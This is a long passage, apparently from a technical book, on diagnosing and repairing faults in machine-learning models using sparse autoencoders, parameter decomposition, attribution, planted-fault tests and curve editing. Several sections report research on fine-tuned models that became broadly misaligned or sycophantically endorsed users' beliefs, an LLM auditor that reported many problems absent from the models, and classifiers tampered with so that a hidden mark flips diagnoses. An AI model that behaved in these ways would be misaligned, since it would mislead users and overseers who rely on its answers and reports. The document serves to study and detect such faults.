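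The adversarial test also revealed weaknesses. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals, the output differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83. This rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, compared with about 67 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant components matter a great deal. The researchers argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, because an optimiser can combine many tiny interference effects that would never matter in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

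The number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, even when the number allowed was raised up to eightfold. This is encouraging because methods that split a network's activity tend to use whatever capacity they have, often by dividing one general feature into several narrow ones. With those methods, an investigator may trace the same fault to a different feature depending on the size of the dictionary.

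### From a pronoun to its components

The model gives "her" a 59% probability as the next word after "The princess lost". The researchers found two main paths through the components behind this prediction. On one, components detect that "princess" is female, and an attention layer carries this information to the next word. On the other, components detect that "lost" is a verb that an object pronoun could follow. Removing a single component from the end of the first path made "his" the model's top prediction.

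If the model had written "his", the first path would be the obvious place to look for the fault. A similar analysis of "The prince lost" suggests that the model defaults to "his" when nothing marks the subject as female, so the fault could be a missing signal rather than a wrong one.

The search can also give a misleadingly simple answer. When the researchers tested circuits only by removing all the other components, they found a circuit of six components that gave "her" a probability of 90%, well above the full model's 59%. A higher probability than the full model's is a warning sign, because the circuit has probably left out components that favour other words. When an optimiser chose which of the removed components to restore, the probability fell below 0.05%. A circuit of 150 components, found with adversarial testing, still gave 44% under the same kind of attack, but the researchers did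 not try to explain all 150.

### Editing one component by hand

If a component really does what its description says, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They took one of these and replaced its output pattern u with one that strongly promotes the letter "o", while leaving the input pattern v alone:

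W′ = W − uvᵀ + u_new vᵀ

The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is good evidence that the component's input pattern matches the start of an emoticon, but weaker evidence about what the component did before the edit, because the researchers had replaced its output.

The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby words, but not on text in general. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects on both. The researchers say they chose the emoticon task because a few of the model's components seemed to do only that task. A hand edit may therefore be most useful when the fault is narrow and there are too few good examples for training.

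### Tracing bad answers to features

Sparse autoencoders represent the activity in one layer, rather than the weights, as a sum of features. OpenAI has used them to study the problem seen in the Concept Influence experiments, where fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain causes wider misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after such fine-tuning. They picked out the features whose activity had changed most, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Several of the features seemed to represent misaligned personas, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled the bad behaviour most strongly.

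That approach needs a good earlier version of the model for comparison, and the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) developed a method that can find candidate features using only the faulty model. They collect prompts that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well, then estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer.

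For feature i and token t of the prompt, the attribution is

δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the layer's activity at that token, ā is its average over many prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient gₜ measures how the loss on the answer would change if the activity changed slightly. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, so δ estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level.

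Suppose the gradient of the loss along a feature's direction is −2, the feature's activity is 0.8 and its average activity is 0.3. Returning the feature to its average would then raise the loss by about δ = −2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 1, which would cut the answer's probability to about 37% of its former value.

The method averages δ over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the result for the good answer from the result for the bad one. It then averages this difference over many pairs of answers. The subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their subject. Using gradients avoids a separate run of the model for each feature, which makes the method fast enough for a dictionary of two million features.

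The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the feature's actual level and its average. Suppose a model chooses between two answers using a log-odds score of 8, and one feature contributes 10 to it. The chosen answer has a probability of 99.97%, so small changes in the score barely change the loss, and the feature's estimated effect is only 0.003. But removing the feature would lower the score to −2 and the probability to 12%, which raises the loss by 2.1, so the estimate would rank the feature that decided the answer near the bottom. Integrated gradients, the method behind Steerling's input tool, can reduce this problem but takes more computation.

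### The "provocative" feature

The first case study used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that also behaved badly on other subjects. The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The words most closely associated with these features included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

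The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. This time there were 148 pairs. The same feature came first in both cases, even though the two faults seem quite different.

The researchers then tested the features by steering, weakening each one in the faulty model and strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than of those chosen by how much their activity differed between the two models. The shared feature had the strongest effect when strengthened, increasing misaligned behaviour by 53% in the first case and unwanted agreement by 40% in the second.

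The feature, which the researchers called "provocative", is most active on long political arguments, and strengthening it makes the model's answers aggressive and extreme. This shows that the feature can cause both problems, but almost any model would probably behave worse if made more inflammatory. Weakening features in the faulty model is a better test of what caused the original answers, and many of the top 100 reduced the bad behaviour when weakened.

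A feature that passes both tests may not be the root cause. In the health case, the earliest known fault is the inaccurate training data. The feature may be one way that data affected the model's other answers, and suppressing the feature would leave the data in place for the next model.

### How far to trust the features

A sparse autoencoder is a trained network, and another training run may produce different features. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random starting point changes. The order of the training data also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary much more. This is a particular problem for root-cause analysis, because the feature behind an unusual answer may well be a rare one.

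In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features in artificial activity, which they created by combining 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four popular designs each explained 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

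The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Features that an automated judge could interpret | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
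| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This shows that good scores on these tests don't prove that the features are real, but not that trained features are no better than random ones. In one of the partly random versions, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that still allows a similarity of up to about 0.6 with a true feature, so this version could learn a lot. In experiments with image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also identified three measures that clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activity.

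Steering results are also uneven. In OpenAI's case studies, many, but not all, of the top 100 features changed the behaviour. A feature may fail to change it because the attribution was wrong or because other features carry the same information. A feature can also change the behaviour for the wrong reason if its direction contains several concepts. Partly random features worked as well as trained ones for targeted edits, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the feature's label is right.

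A feature also doesn't show how the network calculated it. Transcoders are meant to show this by imitating a layer's calculation with sparse features, and cross-layer transcoders imitate all the layers together. Researchers can make the imitation match the original exactly on one prompt, but only by copying the original's attention patterns and adding a correction for each layer's error. Barez and colleagues report that without such corrections, the imitation of an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Any cause hidden in the corrections remains unexplained, as with the residuals in PRISM and Steerling.

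### Size, cost and precision

OpenAI says sparse models are hard to keep interpretable when scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with 416 million weights but set at most 90% to zero, leaving at least about 42 million nonzero. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

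| | Sparse training | Parameter decomposition | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size reached | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 67 million parameters | Large commercial models |
| Works on an existing model | Only through bridges | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an equally capable dense model | A new decomposition for each model, then a search for each prediction | About 12 hours on one A100 chip for one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model |
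| What it can point to | Individual connections | Pieces of particular weight matrices | Patterns of activity in one layer |
| Main risk | Pruning invents a circuit | "Unimportant" components turn out to matter | Another training run gives different features |

The methods that locate a fault most precisely work only on the smallest models. Sparse models take more compute both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever be as efficient as dense ones. An autoencoder takes less compute but loses more of the model's calculation. When OpenAI replaced the activity in a single layer of GPT-4 with the version reconstructed by a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model performed as if it had received only 10% of its training. The equivalent figure was between 8% and 27% when Bushnaq and colleagues removed unimportant components throughout their small model, although such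 figures are hard to compare between models.

For an anomaly in a large model, a sparse autoencoder is usually the only one of the three tools that investigators can use today. It can help them choose which patterns of activity to examine, but not which weights to repair. Studying less of the model might give more precision. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a network using only the relevant data. Neither group has yet tried its idea on a large model.

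## Testing whether the diagnosis is right

Each method so far identifies a suspected cause, such as a mistyped income, a bend in a risk curve, a named concept or a group of weights. A plausible cause is easy to mistake for the real one, so the investigator should look for tests that the diagnosis could fail.

Lee and colleagues argue that explanations of models must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible test result would prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up when people repeat the analysis or use different inputs, and predictive if it helps people anticipate failures nobody has seen yet. The argument builds on a 2020 critique by Leavitt and Morcos, who complained that heat maps and similar pictures often give researchers intuitions but nothing to test. For example, the claim that a dog classifier relies on the background becomes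 testable once someone adds that moving a dog from a forest to a beach will change the classifier's answer.

For debugging, Lee and colleagues want to identify a part of the model that plays a stable role, predict the effects of changing it, and have clear criteria for success. They think many current explanations of neural networks don't meet these requirements, because the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and several features can seem to control one behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

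### Predicting the effect of a change

In the credit example, the investigator could calculate in advance that correcting the income would lower the risk from 71% to 5.7%. If the rerun gives 5.7%, the wrong income explains the high score. If it gives 40%, the live system is doing something that the breakdown left out. Writing the prediction down before the rerun helps, because an investigator who has already seen 40% could easily decide that income had only ever been one of several causes.

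A correct prediction can fit more than one diagnosis. Correcting the income would lower the risk to 5.7% whether a clerk or the feature code made the mistake, so the investigator needs a test whose result would differ between the two. If a clerk made the mistake, most other applicants' incomes should be right. If the code is at fault, everyone scored with that version should have an income a thousand times too small.

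The investigator should also change the parts that supposedly don't matter. In an additive model this is a formality, but in a neural network almost any disturbance can change the output. In the test of Steerling-8B's medical answers, changing random concepts corrected at least as many mistakes as changing the suspected ones. Changing the "unimportant" parts separately and in different combinations also helps, because removing them all at once can make their effects cancel out.

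### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions that a model's explanations must meet before they call the model inherently interpretable:

- Nativeness: the parts named in the explanation take part in calculating the output.
- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing those parts.
- Validity: the changes are of a kind that training prepared the model for.
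- Interpretation: the descriptions people read match what the parts actually encode.
- Coverage: the named parts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the residual.

Agreement has a formula:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the score of an output. Δℓ is the change in the score when someone alters a part and reruns the model. Δ̂ℓ is the change calculated from the explanation alone, before the rerun, and ξ is the tolerance.

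Suppose a support desk uses a neural network to score messages for urgency, and a message about a routine change of address gets a score of 4.0. An explanation method attributes 2.5 of this to a feature labelled "anger" and nothing to one labelled "weekday". The investigator sets the tolerance at 0.3 and switches each feature off in turn. The table shows two possible results for each feature.

| Feature switched off | Predicted change | Observed change | Difference | Result |
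|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −2.5 | −2.4 | 0.1 | Pass |
| Anger | −2.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 | Fail |
| Weekday | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Pass |
| Weekday | 0 | −2.3 | 2.3 | Fail |

If the score falls by only 0.8 without the anger feature, the method may have overestimated the feature's effect, or another part of the network may carry the same information. If switching off the weekday feature lowers the score by 2.3, even a perfect result for anger is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because the network may react that way to any disturbance. The investigator should choose the tolerance before running the test, because a change of −0.8 would pass with a tolerance of 2.

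A change is worth making only if it is a valid test of the diagnosis. Replacing a word with a mask is a fair test of Steerling-8B because the model was trained on masked text. For changes to concepts, Madsen and colleagues require activations to stay within the range observed or sampled in training. Setting "anger" to ten times its highest normal level would mostly show how the network behaves when broken.

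A feature can pass the agreement test even if its label is wrong. The "anger" feature might actually respond to capital letters, which the customer used for a postcode. Switching it off would still have the predicted effect, but the support desk would wrongly look for a fault in how the network detects emotion. Madsen and colleagues therefore separate causal faithfulness, which covers nativeness, agreement and validity, from semantic faithfulness, which covers interpretation and coverage. They classify concept leakage as a failure of interpretation. To test the label, the investigator could try angry messages in lower case and polite ones in capitals.

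The five conditions make a useful checklist, but how hard each one is to meet depends on the model. In a design like Steerling's, concept contributions add up to the score, so agreement holds exactly, with a tolerance of zero. We learn nothing new about the model by checking it, and the conditions that could fail are interpretation and coverage. For a sparse autoencoder's features or a SHAP value, agreement could also fail, so we need to check it each time. Guide Labs also lets users choose the tolerance and the required coverage, so the strength of the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" depends on the values they choose.

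### Trying the explanation on new cases

An explanation that fits the cases used to find it may fail on others. In a thought experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for "doctor", and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". An investigator finds a neuron that determines this choice and is active for every doctor in the data. The obvious diagnosis is that the model assumes doctors are men.

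But suppose every doctor in that data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then be detecting men, in which case its role in choosing the gender would not show bias. More examples of the same kind would never settle the question, whereas two new kinds of sentence could:

| Person in the sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| A male doctor | Active | Active |
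| A female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| A male teacher | Inactive | Active |

This also happens with real models. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusal that researchers had identified in chat conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The circuits that pruning found for "her" and "him" also failed when both names in the sentence had the same gender. OpenAI's bracket circuit did better, because researchers used it to predict errors on new lists before looking for them.

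The diagnosis should be tested on new cases where it and the best alternative explanation predict different outputs, because a random sample of ordinary cases will often fit both. For a suspicious risk curve, these might be patients from a hospital with a different treatment rule.

### Planting a known fault

When a method finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound, or it may have a kind of fault the method can't detect. One way to find out is to put such a fault into a copy of the model and see whether the method finds it.

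In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and tested 15 methods that highlight the pixels that mattered to a prediction. For one fault, they trained a network on images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the fault. The heat maps did highlight the background. They were compared with a target map based only on what each method highlighted in the background, and their similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. Against a stricter target that covered the whole background evenly, the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.70, though a random map would have scored almost zero.

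The methods did much worse on other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the heat maps for those images looked much like those from a network trained on the right labels. When they replaced a network's upper layers with random weights, several methods produced almost the same heat maps as before, so those methods could not reveal a fault in those layers. A network trained on clothing and a network trained on other images also produced similar-looking heat maps for pictures of clothing, although for most methods the two maps' pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

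A method's success at finding one kind of fault is weak evidence that it will find another. An investigator who suspects wrong labels should therefore test the method by planting wrong labels at about the rate that would explain the anomaly.

Testing the method on copies with no planted fault is just as important. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on stroke patients and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies lowered the log-odds for a subgroup of patients by 1. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added a step of 1, up or down, to the log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, missed only the smallest reversal, of a risk factor that added 0.29 to the log-odds in the original model. The other reversed factors had effects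 of at least 0.44.

Astra also reported problems in 21 of its 24 runs on the unaltered models. It listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on these models, compared with 10.0 on the flawed ones. A program checked 1,089 of the reported problems against the models, and 60% failed. Most of the failures described something real but too small to meet the threshold of 0.25 in log-odds, and 15% of the checked problems did not seem to be in the model at all. Someone who knew only that Astra had found 96% of the flaws would trust its reports far too much.

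Even the 96% may be too high for real investigations, because the planted flaws were mostly large and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. The comparison script had an even easier task, because the researchers who wrote it knew what they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors.

*Debugging Tests* measured whether heat maps changed when a fault was present, but an explanation can be accurate and still not help anyone fix the fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes planting malfunctions in programs that learn by trial and error, and scoring each explanation by how well it helps someone repair the program. The paper predicts, but has not shown, that some explanations will make repairs worse than having no explanation, because they will point with high confidence to a real symptom instead of the cause.

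### The Rashomon effect

A diagnosis can pass all these tests and stop being true when someone retrains the model. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models can predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the lowest loss found. If the lowest loss is 0.200 and ε is 5%, the set includes every model with a loss of up to 0.210. Two of these models can give the same prediction for different reasons.

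Two versions of the credit model with two income records made identical predictions on the training data, but their predictions moved in opposite directions when the bank's record was wrongly zero. An investigator could correctly trace an applicant's high risk to the missing bank income in one version, but if the lender then retrained on the same data, the same mistake could make applicants look safer.

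Real models also vary in this way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews several relevant studies. Watson and colleagues found in 2022 that SHAP and integrated gradients could give noticeably different explanations after changes as small as using different random starting weights or reordering the training examples. Bogaert and colleagues found substantial differences between language models that performed about equally well. Poiret and colleagues reported that explanations became more stable as the amount of training data grew.

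When two models have different explanations for the same prediction, both explanations may be right, because the models may work differently. Repeating the agreement test on each model can show which explanations hold for that model.

Madsen and colleagues argue that Steerling's design reduces the problem because every training run would use the same list of concepts, the same mask for missing words and the same way of adding up contributions. This makes two versions easier to compare. But they acknowledge that the parameters still differ between runs, so "Risk and Danger" could contribute a lot to an answer in one version and very little in the next.

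The practical remedy is to retrain the model several times with different random settings and check how often the fault returns. A fault that appears in nine versions out of ten probably comes from the data or the design, while one that appears in a single version may be a quirk of that run, although the data may still have allowed it. The asthma pattern appeared in readable rules, logistic regression and additive models, which was a strong sign that it came from the hospital records. For a large language model, even one extra training run may cost too much, and a diagnosis of its internal features then applies only to the version examined.

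### Whether explanations help people notice faults

All these tests assume that someone has noticed a problem. The best-known experiments on whether transparency helps with this found that people noticed fewer of a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and, for all but one unusual apartment, the same predictions.

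The model obviously overvalued bathrooms. Each one added $350,000 to the price, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But participants who saw either model's weights corrected the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment less than those who saw no weights.

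A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed it again. The researchers think the weights gave people too much to look at, so they missed what was odd about the apartment. The effect of the message fits this explanation well, although the experiments did not measure attention directly.

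The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an engineer looking for a fault is in a different position. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment by looking at the weights and seeing where the model would go wrong, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Transparency seems to have helped the people searching for a fault and hindered those just using the model.

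Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Each cell in the table is a median rating.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
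| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They rejected models with random upper layers and models tested on unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. The heat maps were most informative for the model that relied on the background. Most participants said the highlighted area was not what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Dog breeds may have been too easy a test, since people who can check the answer themselves need an explanation less.

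Newer studies are slightly more encouraging. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine on too little data, so it made errors such as predicting more bicycle rentals in high winds. They showed 42 people the model's curves and predictions, along with the actual rentals for 16 practice cases. On new cases, participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. When asked which range of a feature contained a large model error, they chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

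Participants could often improve on the model without knowing where it was wrong. They may have used common sense about cycling or learned from the practice cases. The study could not rule this out because it had no group that worked without the curves. A chat assistant that answered questions about the model did not help more than a fixed page of questions and answers.

In another study of bicycle rentals, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw a transparent model made smaller errors on average than those who saw an opaque one, but the paper describes this only as a trend. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), members of the public changed more concepts in a concept bottleneck model when the model was inaccurate, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. Experts in the same research gave the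 model's predictions little weight and preferred their own intuition.

None of these studies involved professional investigators tracing a real fault, and studies of people are rare in general. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI included a study with people. Still, the existing evidence supports two easy precautions: writing down an expected answer before looking at the model's, and having software flag unusual inputs.

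### Interpretable models that mislead

People can also trust an explanation because it looks right. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) studies image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are stored examples that users can view. Developers often describe such models as intrinsically interpretable. A typical explanation of a bird's species shows its wing beside a similar wing from the training images.

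Baniecki and Biecek replaced the bird prototypes in three models with pieces of car photographs. The best model still identified the species correctly 85.7% of the time, down from 87.2%, and the worst fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. One altered model recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight.

The prototypes were part of the calculation both before and after the change, so these models meet Guide Labs' nativeness condition. The failure is in how people interpret the prototypes. Two image parts that the network scores as similar may not look similar to a person, and when both are wings, people assume that the network compares them as they would. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. The result shows that good accuracy and a sensible-looking match are weak evidence that the network uses the features a person sees, though it doesn't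 show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless.

A second set of experiments used classifiers of skin lesions and bone X-rays that had been tampered with so that a small mark in the image usually reversed the diagnosis. In one version, the explanation stayed much the same as for the unmarked image, and in another, it highlighted something unrelated. Someone who only read the explanations could easily have missed the real cause. Covering different parts of the image and rerunning the model would be a better test, because the diagnosis should change back when the mark is covered.

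These attacks require access to the model or its training, so they are an unlikely cause of an everyday anomaly. But a network can also learn to rely on a mark without any tampering, as the X-ray network did with the word "portable". Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to fool, since a doctor can compare a named concept with the image, but they did not test this.

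## Choosing and making the repair

Several repairs can remove the same anomalous prediction, but some leave the fault in place. In the credit example, a clerk entered an income of 48,000 as 48, which raised the applicant's predicted risk to 71%. The lender could correct the entry, make the form reject incomes under 1,000, or lower the left end of the income curve. Lowering the curve would also reduce this applicant's predicted risk, but it would give a low risk to people who actually earn almost nothing.

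### Matching the repair to the fault

The times in this table are rough and leave out testing.

| Fault | Repair | Speed | Reach | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong input | Correct it, or reject it and ask again | Minutes | One case | The source of the error stays; rejection delays a decision |
| Feature code | Fix the code and recompute | Hours or days | Every case that uses the feature | A model trained on the faulty values gets unfamiliar ones |
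| Training data or labels | Clean or relabel, then retrain | Days to months | The whole model | Any prediction can change, including right ones |
| A relationship that runs the wrong way | Constrain it and retrain | Hours or days | The feature's whole range | Other features can undo the constraint |
| Part of a learned curve | Edit it by hand | Minutes | Everyone in the edited range | The edit may be wrong, and retraining erases it |
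| A concept | Suppress it | Immediate | Every output that uses the concept | The symptom may go while the cause stays |
| A weight | Change it | Minutes, once someone has found it | Every input that uses the weight | The weight may have other uses |
| The expectation | Correct it | Minutes | Later reviews | A real fault may go unrepaired |

Repairing feature code can cause new errors if the same code prepared the training data. Suppose the code had divided every income by 1,000 from the start. The model would have learned its income curve on that scale, where 48 is an ordinary value. If engineers fixed only the live code, the model would receive values like 48,000 and treat every applicant as extremely rich. They would need to retrain the model and release it together with the new code.

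A model trained to predict the wrong target has no quick repair. If it predicts health care costs but doctors care about illness, its developers have to choose a new target and retrain it.

### Why deleting a suspect feature often fails

Deleting a feature that has a misleading effect and retraining the model often fails because correlated features take over the effect.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers. Staff used to check self-employed applicants by hand and approve only the safest, so 4% of them defaulted, compared with 10% of employees. The lender now wants to use a model without those checks, so the low default rate for the self-employed is misleading. The records also show that most of the self-employed filed a business tax return and most employees didn't, but within each group, people who filed one defaulted at the same rate as people who didn't.

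| Borrowers | Number | Original model | Retrained without self-employment | Self-employment effect removed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, with return | 1,800 | 4% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Self-employed, no return | 200 | 4% | 9.85% | 10% |
| Employee, with return | 200 | 10% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Employee, no return | 7,800 | 10% | 9.85% | 10% |

The original model subtracts 6 percentage points for self-employment and nothing for the tax return. Without the self-employment feature, the retrained model can only compare people who filed a return with people who didn't. Of the 2,000 who filed one, 72 self-employed borrowers and 20 employees defaulted (4.6%). Of the other 8,000, 788 defaulted (9.85%). The tax return now lowers the predicted risk by 5.25 points, so most self-employed applicants get almost the same prediction as before. The model is also now wrong about employees who filed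 a return, and it no longer has a self-employment term that might make a reviewer suspicious.

The last column shows what happens if the lender keeps the feature during training and then sets its effect to zero. This works because the original model gave the tax return no weight. If training had split the 6 points equally between the two features, as explainable boosting machines tend to do, the edit would have removed only 3, and the lender would have had to edit both effects. The 10% is also a guess, since nobody knows how often self-employed applicants would default without the checks.

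An effect can also appear in features that nobody suspects. Removing asthma from the pneumonia model would leave similar patterns in place for chest pain and, according to AAAS, heart disease.

### Constraining the model

If experts know which direction a relationship should run, they can impose a monotonic constraint, which forces a feature's effect to go in that direction only. For example, a constraint can prevent the predicted risk of default from falling as debt rises. Tree-based software enforces the constraint during training by rejecting any split that would violate it.

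Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the cost on five public credit datasets. Koklev used three popular programs for gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, and trained each with and without constraints. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The cost was the percentage by which AUC fell:

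cost = 100 × (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and a million borrowers, the constraints reduced performance by at most about 0.2%. The loss was largest on a dataset of about 10,500 Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 features. AUC fell by 2.4% on average, and the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, got 12.9% worse. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates would probably care more about the Brier score.

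Koklev also used one of the programs to deliberately constrain the features in the wrong direction. The average loss in predictive performance rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset it rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. A surprisingly large loss may therefore mean that the expert has the direction wrong. This isn't a reliable test, because on the Polish data the loss from the wrong direction was only 1.6 times the loss from the right one.

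A small average loss in performance can hide larger changes for some people. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, found that constraints pushed individual estimates of default risk towards the mean in data from Lending Club, an online lender. Estimated risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid.

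Constraining a feature, like deleting it, can fail to correct a model's predictions if another feature is correlated with it. Suppose a model contains two copies of the debt ratio, and in the training data the log-odds of default misleadingly fall by 1 as the ratio rises from 40% to 60%. If the developers require only the first copy's effect to rise, training can produce a model in which the first copy adds 1 over that range and the second subtracts 2. The first copy's curve then rises as required, but the predicted log-odds still fall by 1.

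For this reason, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation generally recommends training without constraints and correcting the curve afterwards. The library's correction function changes only the feature's own curve, so the prediction can still move the wrong way if the feature also appears in pair terms. When the rule has to hold everywhere, the documentation advises leaving those terms out of the model.

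In *Monotone models*, a public discussion among the library's users and developers, Garve argued instead that constraints belong in training, because a later correction only alters what the model has already learned. Caruana, one of the developers, replied with the example of the duplicate feature, but agreed that training is the best place for constraints when every feature needs one, as can happen in regulated lending. Another participant pointed out that a U-shaped debt curve could force a lender to tell applicants that their debt was both too high and too low.

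### Editing a curve with GAM Changer

GAM Changer is a free tool for editing additive models by hand in a web browser. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presented an early version, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) reported how doctors and data scientists used it.

The user loads a trained model and a sample of cases, chooses a feature, and sees its curve with a histogram of the data. Dragging a rectangle over part of the curve selects it and opens a toolbar. The user can then:

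- drag the selected points up or down
- replace them with a straight line
- set them all to the value at the left end, the value at the right end, or the average
- make them rise or fall steadily
- set them to zero, which removes their effect

The fourth option uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never moves in the wrong direction, giving more weight to values with more data. Suppose the scores of three neighbouring bins should never fall, but they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The second bin has 100 patients and the third has 300. The method replaces the last two scores with their weighted average, (100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.35, so the scores become 0.2, 0.35 and 0.35.

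As the user edits, one panel updates the accuracy, the AUC and the counts of each kind of error. The user can see these for all the cases, for those in the selected range, or for one group, such as women. Another panel compares the people in the selected range with everyone else and lists the features that differ most first. A third panel stores a copy of the model after each edit, with the time and a description. The user can add the reason for the edit or return to an earlier version, and must confirm every edit before saving the final model.

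Wang and colleagues worked with a doctor to repair the pneumonia model using the tool. The predicted likelihood of death rose by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87, and they worried that patients aged 81 to 86 might miss care because the model underestimated their risk. They replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line. For example, if the curve had given +0.2 at 81 and +0.5 at 87, an 84-year-old would now get +0.35. The repair assumes that the scores at 81 and 87 are right and only those in between are wrong.

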